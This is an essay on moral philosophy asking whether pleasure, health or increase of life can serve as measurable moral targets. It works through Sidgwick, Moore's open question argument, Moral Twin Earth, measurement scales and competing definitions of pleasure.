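# Pleasure, Health and Increase of Life as Measurable Moral Targets

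## What it takes for a measure to guide moral action

Moral philosophers have often tried to replace the notion of the good, which nobody can measure, with a quantity that people can measure and act to increase. Pleasure is the oldest and best-known candidate. In the nineteenth century, several writers who tried to base ethics on biology added health and the amount of life. An *operational moral target* is a quantity that people can measure without first judging what is good, and that someone instructs an agent, such as an official or a public body, to increase.

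Suppose a health minister has ten million pounds left in the year's budget, enough for either 1,000 hip replacements or a cancer drug that gives 200 patients two more years of life each. She has been told to do the most good, but she can't act on that instruction because it doesn't specify how to weigh relief from a painful hip against a year of life. The drug is better if she counts years of life added, since it adds 400 and the hip replacements add none, but the hip replacements are better if she counts patients helped. She could also count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight for the patient's state of health. If a new hip raises that weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, and the cancer patients spend their extra years at 0.7, the hip replacements add 2,000 QALYs and the drug adds 280. She could act on any of these measures, but they don't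 all favour the same treatment, so she needs a reason to choose one measure over the others.

The writers who proposed the main measures had large hopes for them. Jeremy Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that pain and pleasure alone point out what people ought to do. He wanted a single standard for private conduct and for law, and he took the value of a pleasure to depend chiefly on its intensity and duration. Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), measured the quantity of life as its length multiplied by its "breadth", the amount of activity at each time. He feared that moral rules were losing the authority of their supposed sacred origin and wanted to give them a scientific basis before they decayed. Leslie Stephen, in *The Science of Ethics* (1882), proposed as his measure the health of society, which he regarded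 as an organism. He had started as a disciple of the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, but Darwin's and Spencer's books persuaded him that ethics needed to be restated to fit the theory of evolution.

### Three claims about a proxy

A *proxy* is a quantity that people use in place of the good because it is easier to measure. Someone who recommends a proxy may be making any of these claims:

- **Meaning:** the word "good" means the proxy, as "bachelor" means an unmarried man.
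- **End:** the proxy is the only thing good in itself, whatever the word "good" means.
- **Sign:** the proxy reliably goes up when things get better and down when they get worse, whether or not it is itself good.

If the claim about meaning were true, it would settle the other two, but it doesn't follow from them. Much confusion comes from arguing for a modest claim and then acting on a strong one.

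In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick denied that "good" means "pleasant", although he was a utilitarian who thought happiness the ultimate good. A hedonist who says that pleasure is the good means to tell people something, but if the two words had the same meaning, he would be telling them only that pleasure is pleasure. The words may still apply to exactly the same things, much as "equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to the same triangles but differ in meaning. Sidgwick also observed that connoisseurs often still rank wines correctly after their own enjoyment of wine has faded, so a judgement that a wine is good cannot just be a report of pleasure. G. E. Moore later built a more general argument, the open question argument, on a similar thought. Sidgwick meant his argument to apply only to the meaning of "good", and it leaves open the hedonist claim that pleasure is the ultimate end.

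The difference between an end and a criterion matters in practice. An *end* is what someone holds to be good for its own sake, and a *criterion* is a sign by which people tell better from worse. In the chapter *Good and Bad Conduct*, Spencer argued that conduct which furthers life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. He thought optimists and pessimists both accept this test but disagree about the result. Pleasure was therefore his end, and increase of life was a sign of it. He had already explained how the two relate in an 1863 letter to Mill, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* reproduces. In the letter he held that happiness is the ultimate end, but that moral science should deduce from the laws of life which kinds of action produce it. People should then follow these deductions as rules, without estimating happiness case by case.

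Each claim needs a different kind of support. Evidence about how people use words bears on the claim about meaning, and moral argument bears on the claim about ends. The claim about signs is harder to check than an ordinary empirical claim. A doctor who takes high blood pressure as a sign of coming strokes can check by counting strokes. Nobody can count goodness that way, so an investigator who wants to check that a proxy moves with the good needs at least a rough account of what is good from elsewhere. The minister's QALYs are an example. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes QALYs as rough measures of how healthy a person is, which people frequently use as indicators of welfare. Using them this way makes a claim about signs, and that claim presupposes some view of what welfare is.

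### Theories of wellbeing

Most of the available views concern *wellbeing*, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families.

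*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so that a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. On *desire theories*, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. On *objective-list theories*, several things are good for a person, such as knowledge and friendship, and at least some of them benefit her for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

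Measurement has already had some influence on which of these views people hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the present dominance of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasures are in people's heads and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which people reveal in their choices. This made the subject more tractable, but it doesn't show that satisfying preferences is what makes a life good. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, is free and is always available. Every morning the user wakes with a strong desire for it, which he satisfies, and going without would make him suffer. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, he has a reason to take up the habit, since it guarantees him another strong, satisfied desire every day. Few people would think his life had improved. Some desire theorists answer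 by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict, which resolves the objection but makes wellbeing harder to measure again.

### Tests for a target

A quantity used as a moral target needs an *independent definition*, one that uses no evaluative word such as "good", "desirable" or "proper". Spencer argued that theories based on perfection lack one. Perfection, he wrote, is just goodness in the highest degree, so to explain good conduct by perfection is "indirectly to define good conduct in terms of itself". Yet his own chapter ends by naming "a desirable state of feeling" as the ultimate moral aim, and the word "desirable" may make this definition circular too.

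People must also be able to measure the quantity more confidently than they can judge the good directly, or substituting it for the good gains nothing. The Spectator's review *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"* (1882) objected that Stephen's doctrine requires people to judge what makes a society healthy better than they judge what is moral, and the reviewer thought the opposite was true. Sidgwick made a similar complaint, quoting Stephen's own description of the sociology of the day as a collection of "unverified guesses". Sidgwick conceded, however, that a fully constructed science of society would probably make Stephen's criterion the more precise one.

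A measure also needs a rule for adding the quantity up over times and persons. Bentham's rule for a single life is to multiply intensity by duration. The *Well-Being* entry tests this rule by comparing eighty years of rich human life with the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels one faint pleasure for as long as it lives. If the oyster's pleasure is a thousandth as intense as the average human pleasure, the totals are equal at 80,000 years, and after that the oyster's is larger. Some people accept this result, while many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. A plain sum also ignores order. Several philosophers think that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which gets worse, even when the totals are equal. To add across persons, the rule must also fix how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

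A measure can guide moral action only if there is reason to think the quantity it measures is good, or at least a dependable sign of the good. Darwin suggested that the general good consists in rearing the greatest possible number of individuals in full health and vigour. In his 1876 article *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*, Sidgwick allowed that reducing wellbeing to mere being, the capacity of living things to survive and multiply, would be a most important contribution to ethics. But he thought the reduction failed because it implied that fertility would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts, and that the oldest species would seem the best, since they have shown the most evidence that they can last. He later raised the same doubt about Stephen's criterion, because one of two societies equally likely to survive may be far happier than the other.

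Finally, a measure must still lead people to the good when they act on it. A proxy that tracks the good may stop doing so once people try to raise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Aiming directly at a true end may also make it harder to achieve. People who consciously aim at their own pleasure find it hard to become absorbed in the games and books that would give it to them. If hedonists are right, pleasure is still good in this case, but these people get less of it.

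### What the numbers permit

Whether we can add up a set of scores depends on what the numbers stand for. The usual classification has four levels of measurement, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in *Science* in 1946, as Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales* recounts. At the lowest level, numbers are only labels, like those on players' shirts. The other three levels matter for moral targets, and the examples below come from *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

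| Scale | Example | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Diamond (10) is harder than corundum (9), but not by how much |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | The step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 is not twice as hot as 10 |
| Ratio | Length | Four metres is twice two metres, because zero means no length at all |

An ordinal scale is too weak for the minister's purposes. Suppose patients rate their condition from 1 to 4. One treatment moves a patient from 1 to 3, a gain of two points, and another moves a patient from 3 to 4, a gain of one. Only the order of the ratings has meaning on an ordinal scale, so the researcher could equally have labelled the four conditions 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first treatment would then still raise the rating by two points, but the second would raise it by seven and appear to do more.

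An interval scale removes this problem, provided that one unit means the same for every patient. Its zero is still arbitrary, so any score *u* could be replaced by *au* + *b*, where *a* is a positive number. For *n* people, the new total is *a* times the old total plus *nb*. This does not affect the ranking of two policies that cover the same number of people for the same number of years, because *nb* is the same for both, but it can change the ranking when one policy adds lives or years of life, as in the minister's choice. If she raises every health weight by 0.1, the gain from the hip operations remains 2,000, since those patients live equally long with or without surgery, but the gain from the drug rises from 280 to 320. To compare longer life with better life, she needs a zero that is not arbitrary. For pleasure, the obvious zero is what Spencer called the "indifference-point", where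 consciousness is neither agreeable nor painful.

Statisticians have never agreed about Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that people who used the scheme to guide the design of statistical software had not answered the classical criticisms of it. The arithmetic above shows only which changes of label would alter the decision, so it does not depend on the scheme.

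### A dilemma for any target

Sidgwick noticed that Stephen's "health" could mean two things, and the same choice arises for the other candidates. Health may mean whatever state of a society tends to preserve that society. An investigator can in principle find out which states do that without any view about value, but someone must still show that preservation is good or goes along with something good. Alternatively, health may mean the state that tends to preserve *desirable* existence. There is then no need to ask whether health is worth having, but the investigator must decide which kinds of existence are desirable before measuring anything, and the measure was supposed to answer that question.

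A proxy defined independently of value lacks a proof that it is good. A *circular definition* relies on the notion of value it was meant to explain, so nobody can measure a proxy defined this way without first judging what is good. If this is right, no proxy can provide both a measurement free of value judgements and a guarantee that the thing measured is worth increasing.

This hypothesis might be wrong in at least two ways. First, the lack of a proof may be less serious than it sounds. A hedonist can reply that anyone who has been in agony already has all the reason there could be to think it bad, and someone who recommends a proxy only as a sign of what is good needs a dependable correlation, not proof that the proxy itself is good. Second, a circular definition may not prevent measurement if people who cannot define health or happiness still agree closely about who has more of it. The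 investigator also doesn't always have to make the value judgements. A researcher who asks patients to rate their own health records their judgements without adding her own to the ratings, although she still has to decide whose ratings to count.

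## The open question argument against defining good

The best-known argument against equating the good with something measurable comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore argued that nobody can define "good" as pleasure or as anything else. If he was right, nobody can defend a moral target by claiming that increasing it is what "doing good" means.

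Moore held the unusual view that to define a thing is to state its parts, as one might define a horse by listing its organs and how they fit together. He thought that goodness, like yellow, has no parts and so cannot be defined. A physicist can say which light vibrations make people see yellow, but the vibrations are not what people mean by the word, and nobody would have looked for them without first noticing the colour. Moore did think that people could define *the good*, the whole of what is good, and he called this the main object of his book. He therefore did not object in principle to the view that pleasure is the only good thing, but he rejected the further claim that being good and being pleasant are the same property.

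### The argument step by step

Moore had two arguments against defining good, which readers often treat as one. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, calls the older one the Barren Tautology Argument. The argument, which draws on a remark of Sidgwick's, is that an empty statement like "pleasure is pleasure" gives nobody a reason to pursue pleasure. Pigden points out that this works only against people who want their definition to also be a recommendation. In 1897 Bertrand Russell had read a paper to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge society, in which he defined the good as what we desire to desire. He wanted to explain why people who think something good are usually moved to pursue it, not to urge anyone to maximise what they desire to desire, so he could readily admit that his definition gave no advice. Pigden suspects that Moore devised the open question argument to answer Russell, although he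 admits that this is speculation.

The argument itself is in section 13 of *Principia*. Here it is in Pigden's reconstruction, with pleasure as the example:

1. Anyone who understands the words can sensibly ask "Is pleasure good?" Knowing what the words mean does not settle the answer, as it does for "Are bachelors unmarried?"
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this by reflecting.
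3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The meaning of a word such as "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not the property of being pleasant.

Moore's main example was Russell's definition of good as what we desire to desire. We can ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and this question is as easy to understand as "Is A good?" If Russell were right, the first question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore thought that nobody has anything so complicated in mind. He invited readers to try the same experiment on every other definition.

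Experiments of this kind test only one definition at a time, so they cannot prove that every possible definition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the usual reply that the case against definition grows stronger as more of the leading candidates fail, especially if they all seem to fail for the same reason. But it isn't clear that the reason is a gap between facts and values. *Principia* defined what one ought to do as what will produce the most good possible. Russell objected that "one ought to do what will produce the most good" isn't trivial either, and Moore soon gave the definition up. Both sides of that definition were evaluative, so an open question may show only that two expressions differ in meaning, whatever the subject.

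### What the "naturalistic fallacy" is

Moore observed that many philosophers find a property that all good things share and then suppose they have said what goodness is. He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. The name is misleading because he also accused philosophers who defined good in terms of a reality beyond nature, and because he was mostly objecting to a false belief rather than a faulty step in reasoning. He was also inconsistent about which belief he meant. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds at least three candidates in *Principia*: that good is definable, that it is identical with some property other than good, and that it is identical with some natural or metaphysical property. In an unfinished preface, Moore admitted that his discussion had been "a mass of confusions" and preferred the third reading, though he then had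 trouble saying which properties count as natural.

People often also use the name "naturalistic fallacy" for inferring "ought" from "is", a step that readers of David Hume have long distrusted. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists this as a separate form of the fallacy, since Moore was concerned with definition and identity rather than inference. Someone who argues "this drug relieves pain, so the doctor ought to prescribe it" infers "ought" from "is" but may have no definition of either "ought" or "good". A philosopher who says that "good" just means "pleasant" makes the mistake Moore described without concluding anything about what anyone should do. The two are connected, because a correct definition would make some of the inferences valid. If "good" did mean "pleasant", then "this bath is pleasant, so it is good" would be as valid as "he is a bachelor, so he is unmarried". Moore's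 argument, if it succeeds, rules out deriving values from facts by definition, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to derive them.

The open question argument also doesn't show that pleasure isn't the good. Moore illustrated the fallacy with Bentham, who called the greatest happiness the right and proper end of human action but also seemed to use "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". On that definition, his first principle means that the greatest happiness is the end which is conducive to the general happiness. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore insisted that Bentham's principle might still be true, but that Bentham had given a bad reason for it and would have had to look for a better one.

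In *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1949), Prior thought that even this overstates what Moore achieved. Prior criticizes people who announce as an important truth that nothing is good except pleasure, but who reply, when asked for evidence, that this is what "good" means. They want the claim to be both informative and impossible to deny, and it can't be both. A naturalist can avoid this objection by giving up the informative claim. He can say that "pleasure is good" is a truism for him, that there is no further property of goodness to discuss, and that his subject is really the study of what causes pleasure. Prior suggested that he call it "Hedonics", and that someone who defines good as what promotes survival call his subject "Biological Strategy". A government could set up a department of Hedonics, but its officials could not then use their definition of "good" to persuade taxpayers that it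 deserved funding.

### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore begs the question. A hedonist who believes that "good" means "pleasant" thinks the meanings of the words settle whether pleasure is good. By treating that question as open, Moore seems to assume that the hedonist is wrong.

Whether Frankena is right that Moore begs the question depends on what "open" means, as Sinclair explains. If a question is open when the meanings of its words leave the answer undecided, the hedonist has no reason to grant that "Is pleasure good?" is open, and Frankena is right. But if a question is open when a speaker who thinks about the words doesn't find the answer settled, a hedonist can agree that this one is open. He can notice that he has to argue for his view and that his opponents don't sound like people who deny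 that bachelors are unmarried. Moore then doesn't beg the question, but he needs the premise that speakers can always recognise synonyms when they reflect.

The premise that speakers always recognise synonyms is hard to believe, because it leads to the paradox of analysis. Suppose someone proposes that "knowledge" means true belief held for good reasons. On this premise, either speakers already knew this, and the analysis teaches them nothing, or they didn't, and it must be wrong. No analysis could then be both correct and informative. Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts, so he could hardly accept this. The way out is to admit that people can use a word correctly without being able to say what it means. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few of them could state the rule, and something similar may be true of the rules for applying "good".

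W. D. Ross, who shared Moore's general view of ethics, noticed a difference between "good" and words that philosophers have managed to analyse. When people accept an analysis of a word, they usually come in time to see it as an explanation of what they had meant all along. This doesn't happen with "good" and "pleasant". Someone convinced that only pleasure is good may still think that people who deny it understand the word "good" perfectly well. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton similarly pointed out in 1992 that people can easily imagine a dispute over whether pleasure is good. Sinclair reports that defenders of this version of the argument admit the question may seem open only because people cling to an illusion about what ethical words mean.

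I think the observation is evidence, and Pigden roughly agrees. He replaces the claim that synonyms are always obvious with a weaker one. If some competent speakers can conceive of a thing that has a property without being good, he argues, this counts against the view that "good" means having that property. He tests this on David Lewis's theory that to be valuable is to be what we would be disposed to desire to desire under ideal conditions. Science fiction readers can imagine that humans are so destructive to other species that our extinction would be good. Even under ideal conditions, humans would presumably not desire to desire it, so it seems that something could be good without meeting Lewis's definition.

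The same method works well against pleasure. Many people think a torturer's delight in his work makes the situation worse, even apart from the victim's suffering. They may be mistaken about ethics, but it is hard to believe they have misunderstood the word "good". Pigden's version has to be repeated for each definition and never gives certainty, but a hedonist who relies on meaning alone has very little reply to it.

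### One property, two concepts

Moore's conclusion that goodness itself is not pleasure depends on the premise that words with different meanings stand for different properties. Many philosophers have rejected this premise since the 1970s. Their standard example is water. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H2O, and during that time a competent speaker could have asked "Is water H2O?" without confusion. "Water" and "H2O" still differ in meaning, but they stand for the same property. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory of meaning behind such examples, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on the world and that speakers may not know what it refers to.

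Perhaps this can happen with goodness as well as water. Several philosophers have defended naturalism along these lines, in different ways. Richard Boyd holds that "good" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, much as the liquid in lakes and rivers regulates the use of "water". Nicholas Sturgeon has argued that goodness could be a natural property even if nobody can define it in other terms. Railton has pursued revisionary definitions, which don't have to match what people already mean.

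These differences matter to anyone looking for a measurable target. With Boyd's theory, an investigator would at least know where to look. If Sturgeon is right, goodness might be a natural property and still be impossible to identify and count without using the word "good". A revisionary definition could supply something countable, but someone would have to show that the revised concept is worth adopting.

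Derek Parfit thought that the comparison with water fails. He argued that the concept of water has a gap in it, because water is whatever has the property that explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. Chemists filled the gap by discovering that this property is being H2O. Parfit thought the concept of good has no such gap, because to be good is just to be good. Boyd would presumably disagree, since on his theory "good" does have a role that some property has to fill. Parfit's reply is therefore convincing mainly to people who already doubt Boyd's theory.

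Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to do better in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts a story of Putnam's about a distant planet whose lakes contain a different clear liquid, which the inhabitants call "water". Their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H2O, so when they say "water is not H2O" they are not contradicting us. The moral version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, goes roughly as follows, here with pleasure and desire as the properties:

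1. Suppose that "good" refers to the natural property that regulates its use, and that on Earth this property is pleasure.
2. Imagine a Twin Earth where people also use "good" to praise things and to decide what to do, but where the satisfaction of desires regulates the word.
3. According to the theory, "good" then refers to pleasure on Earth and to satisfied desire on Twin Earth.
4. A visitor from Earth considers Parfit's addictive drug, which gives no pleasure but satisfies a strong new desire every morning, and says that taking it is not good. A Twin Earther says that it is. If the theory is correct, both of them speak truly and neither contradicts the other.
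5. But they do seem to contradict each other. They look like two people who disagree about whether to take the drug.
6. So "good" does not get its reference in the way that "water" does.

A naturalist can answer that people may disagree without contradicting each other. If two friends have to take one holiday together, and one says "I want to go to the sea" while the other says "I want to go to the mountains", both are telling the truth, but they still disagree about where to go. Likewise, the visitor and the Twin Earther may agree on every fact about the drug, including how much pleasure it gives and how many desires it satisfies, but disagree about what to do.

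In 1912 Moore argued that "good" can't just report the speaker's approval, because then two people who gave opposite verdicts would not be in conflict. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson later replied that moral judgements express feelings, which can conflict even though they are neither true nor false. Moore at first conceded that Stevenson might be right, then went back to his own view and said he couldn't imagine why he had wavered. A naturalist can accept Stevenson's explanation of conflict and still hold that "good" refers to a natural property.

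This answer conflicts with what most people who hear the story would say, which is that at least one of the two is *wrong* about the drug. The naturalist has to explain this impression away. He also has to accept that the Twin Earthers make no mistake about what they call "good" when they use satisfied desire as their target. I would not put too much weight on the story either way, since it relies on confident judgements about what strangers on an imaginary planet mean. But it shows that a naturalist who applies the theory of "water" to "good" needs a separate account of moral disagreement.

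### Where the debate stands

Philosophers now broadly agree that Moore's argument fails as he wrote it. Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Is there a naturalistic fallacy?*, describe a consensus that he conflated words with properties and relied on a paradoxical notion of analysis. Philosophers still disagree about what remains of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, last revised in June 2025, finds nothing like a consensus on its merits. Some philosophers still use it and others think one or more of the objections refute it, but even several critics suspect that Moore noticed something real.

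Non-cognitivists such as R. M. Hare offer an influential guess about what Moore noticed, though Moore never explained his argument this way. They think that calling something good is more like recommending it than describing it. If so, no description can settle whether a thing is good, because a person can accept the whole description and still decline to recommend the thing. On this view, someone who adopts pleasure as a target is committing herself to pursuing it rather than discovering a fact about goodness, and she may still have good reasons for that commitment.

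### Pleasure as a sign of the good

Even on Moore's view, a natural property can be useful to someone who wants to do good. In section 34 of *Principia*, where he discusses Spencer's use of evolution, he allows that a natural property may be a criterion of what is better because it accompanies what is better, and that using it this way involves no fallacy. But he adds that people who use such a criterion must first settle what is better, since otherwise they can't know that the two go together. He also thinks that once they had settled this, they would be very unlikely to need the criterion.

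The demand to settle what is better first is reasonable, but Moore was too quick to conclude that the criterion would then be useless. Knowing what is good doesn't tell anyone how much of it there is. The health minister may be sure that relief from pain is good without knowing which of two clinics relieves more pain, so she still needs something to measure. She doesn't need a complete theory of value to do this. She can check a pain questionnaire on cases where everyone can tell which patient is better off, and then use it where they can't. Moore's pessimism came partly from his belief that many different things are good, including beauty and affection. A simple measure is unlikely to track all of them, but it might work well enough for a minister who is responsible for only some.

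Anyone who hopes to discover that goodness *is* some natural property must also rely on judgements about value. Chemists found out what water is by starting with samples that people already called water. A philosopher who proposes that goodness is pleasure must likewise start with things that people already judge to be good, such as friendships and recoveries from illness, and ask what they have in common.

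This is normal in science and does no harm by itself. Scientists had a similar problem with thermometers. They also correct their starting judgements. People once counted whales as fish and sometimes mistook pyrite for gold, and scientists corrected both judgements using better theories. A hedonist may hope to correct some of our judgements about what is good in the same way.

The hedonist has less evidence for correcting ordinary judgments about what is good than a chemist has for correcting ordinary judgments about what is water. An electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen, and a chemist can confirm this without deciding which liquids should be called water. There are few such results about goodness. When an opponent brings up the torturer's delight, the hedonist replies that the delight is good in itself and that the victim's agony outweighs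 it. Both can agree on how much pleasure and pain there was, so they can't settle the dispute by measurement. The hedonist's best hope is to find enough cases on which nearly everyone agrees and show that pleasure explains them better than its rivals do.

If he succeeds, an official could measure pleasure without having to judge each time what is good, just as a laboratory technician can test for H2O without asking anyone which liquids are water. Someone would still have had to make that judgement when choosing pleasure as the target. The official must also be able to recognise pleasure, and tell more of it from less, without first asking whether an experience is desirable.

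## What pleasure is, and whether it can be defined without "desirable"

A warm bath, a good joke and an elegant proof can all give pleasure, but it is hard to find one sensation they share. The bath loosens the limbs, the joke brings a sudden urge to laugh, and the proof may bring no bodily sensation at all. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. An official who wants to increase pleasure has to solve it, because she can't count pleasures until she knows what makes an experience a pleasure. If she defines pleasures as the desirable experiences, she seems to need a view about what is desirable first.

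A definition should also explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. Heathwood (2006) points out in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that most pairs of sensations, such as middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, aren't opposites. If pleasure and pain were just two more sensations, it would be unclear why anyone should subtract one from the other to find out how well a life is going.

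### How Sidgwick arrived at "desirable"

Sidgwick began with two definitions that contain no evaluative word. Spencer had defined pleasure as a feeling that people seek to bring into consciousness and keep there, and the psychologist Alexander Bain had identified pleasure and pain with motive power. If either was right, an observer could measure a pleasure by how hard someone works to prolong it.

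Sidgwick did not think the bath was a decisive counterexample, even though a person lying in it makes no effort at all. The bather has a latent impulse, which would show if someone tried to pull out the plug. Likewise, someone who has had a dull toothache for a long time may stop trying to do anything about it, but would still accept an offer to end it.

Sidgwick's main objection was that the strength of the impulse does not match the strength of the pleasure. People struggle hard to stop someone tickling them, but being tickled is usually only slightly painful, if at all. Exciting pleasures also move people more than their pleasantness warrants. A gambler may find it harder to leave the roulette table than a walker does to leave a quiet valley, even if the walker is enjoying himself more. Bain had similarly admitted that excitement can carry people beyond the strict value of a pleasure.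 Sidgwick granted that pleasures normally excite desire, but he concluded that the definition was too inexact for measurement.

This objection assumes that people can tell how pleasant a feeling is without considering how strongly it moves them to act. Bain could have denied this and insisted that tickling must be very painful because people fight it so hard, but he would have been contradicting nearly everyone who has been tickled.

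Sidgwick next considered whether "pleasure" might name a simple quality of feeling, like "sweet", which nobody can define but everyone can recognise in different degrees. But the only thing he could find in common across the whole range of pleasures, including subtle intellectual ones, was that people regard them as desirable. He therefore defined pleasure as a feeling which the person having it "at least implicitly" apprehends as desirable or, when comparing it with another, as preferable.

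In the next chapter Sidgwick added that the feeling must seem desirable "considered merely as feeling", apart from its causes, its consequences and anything else that other people could judge. This qualification answers an objection that Fred Feldman and Aaron Smuts raised more recently. They imagine that someone throws a committed ascetic into a warm bath on a cold morning. He enjoys it, but he disapproves of comfort and would rather have stayed cold. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, replies that the warmth is still a pleasure because it seems desirable to the ascetic as a feeling, even if he decides on reflection that it isn't desirable.

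### What is left of hedonism

The definition is awkward for hedonists because Sidgwick used "ultimate good" to mean what is ultimately desirable. If pleasure is desirable feeling, then "pleasure is the ultimate good" means only that nothing is ultimately desirable except desirable feeling. This claim still rules out other candidates, such as knowledge that nobody enjoys having, but it no longer gives any information about pleasure. Sidgwick accepted that the main principle of hedonism would then have "chiefly a negative significance". His contemporaries T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley went further and accused him of turning hedonism into a tautology.

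Shaver argues that Sidgwick conceded too much because he shifted between two definitions of pleasure. In some passages pleasure is feeling that *is* desirable, and in others it is feeling that the person *apprehends* as desirable. The difference matters because appearances can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. According to Sidgwick, the Stoics took a similar view of pleasure: it seems desirable, but we learn through philosophy that it isn't. A Stoic can therefore accept the second definition and reject hedonism without contradicting himself. On that definition, the hedonist makes the substantial claim that feelings that seem desirable really are.

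Shaver's reading also helps the official. Sidgwick's definition does not count as independent, since it contains the word "desirable", but the word is part of a description of somebody's state of mind. An official can record that a bather finds the warmth desirable without deciding whether it is, just as an anthropologist can report that a villager believes in ghosts without believing in them herself. This gives the official something to count but no guarantee that it is good, so the Stoic can still ask why she should increase it.

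A definition of pleasure that uses "desirable" is harder to apply to animals and infants, because they presumably have no concept of desirability. Shaver suggests that a simpler attitude may be enough. When his dog hesitates between coming to his call and eating something foul off the ground, each option seems to the dog to have something in its favour. This is plausible for dogs, but an observer can detect such an attitude only by watching what the dog does. The observer would then be measuring pleasure by its motive power again, with the errors that Sidgwick found in Bain.

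### Pleasure as a feeling

Many philosophers have looked for a definition that avoids "desirable". *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* sorts their proposals into two broad families. On felt-quality theories, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, while on attitudinal theories it is pleasant because of the person's attitude towards it.

Roger Crisp and Smuts defend a felt-quality theory. They agree with Sidgwick that no separate sensation of pleasure accompanies both the bath and the proof, but they think the two experiences share a *hedonic tone*, a quality that never occurs by itself. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, compares this tone to brightness. A lemon and a clear sky look different, but both look bright, and nobody sees brightness without some colour. Perhaps Sidgwick made the same kind of mistake about pleasure as someone who concludes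 that brightness does not exist because bright things share no colour.

The tone theory also fits how people ordinarily explain their preferences. Someone asked why a massage seems desirable will probably say that it is pleasant. If "pleasant" only meant "seems desirable as a feeling", this answer would explain nothing. Crisp and Thomas Hurka add that a person might judge sensations of blue to be desirable while feeling nothing about them, and Sidgwick's definition would still count those sensations as pleasures. Shaver replies that explanations eventually stop on either theory. A tone theorist asked why the special tone seems desirable can only describe the tone, just as a lover of bitter chocolate can only describe the taste.

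The evidence for a common tone comes from introspection, and careful introspectors disagree. Crisp finds that all pleasures feel good, while Feldman thinks that they have "just about nothing in common phenomenologically". The comparison with brightness shows how Feldman might have missed the tone, but it doesn't show that the tone exists. It also doesn't explain why pleasure and pain are opposites, since brightness has no opposite sensation, only a lower degree.

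Whether the tone theory defines pleasure independently of "desirable" depends on what its defenders mean by "feels good". If they use the phrase only as a label for the tone, they could replace it with an arbitrary word, such as "glow", and define pleasure as experience that glows. This definition is independent, but it leaves open whether glowing experiences are worth having. If they mean that the tone is itself a kind of goodness, the definition settles that question, but it is no longer independent because it includes value.

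### Pleasure as an attitude

Feldman takes the attitude of enjoyment as basic. On his theory, a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it is pleased to be having it, much as someone might be pleased that her team won. People can take this attitude to very different things, which explains how a bath and a proof can both be pleasures. The definition contains no word like "good", but it does contain "pleased", so an official using it must already know which attitude to look for. L. W. Sumner objected that a person can be pleased to have pins and needles because she finds the sensation interesting, and this doesn't seem to make it pleasurable.

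Heathwood tries to do without "pleased" as well, by defining sensory pleasure in terms of desire. He starts with the idea that a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants it to occur, and revises the idea when he meets counterexamples:

1. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is not a pleasure, so the definition should count only sensations that a person wants for their own sake.
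2. A man longs to taste a sugary cereal that he loved as a child. He gets exactly that taste and finds it sickly. He wanted it for its own sake beforehand, so the definition should count only what he wants while he is having the sensation.
3. A woman wishes that she could smell roses and doesn't notice that she is already smelling them. Her wish overlaps in time with the smell but gives her no pleasure, so the desire must be directed at the particular sensation that she is aware of.

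In Heathwood's final version, a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if the person wants that particular sensation, at that moment, for its own sake. Pain is a sensation that she wants not to be having, so pleasure and pain are opposites in the same way that wanting something and wanting not to have it are. Since "wants" is not an evaluative word, Heathwood seems to have defined pleasure independently of "desirable", which Sidgwick thought impossible.

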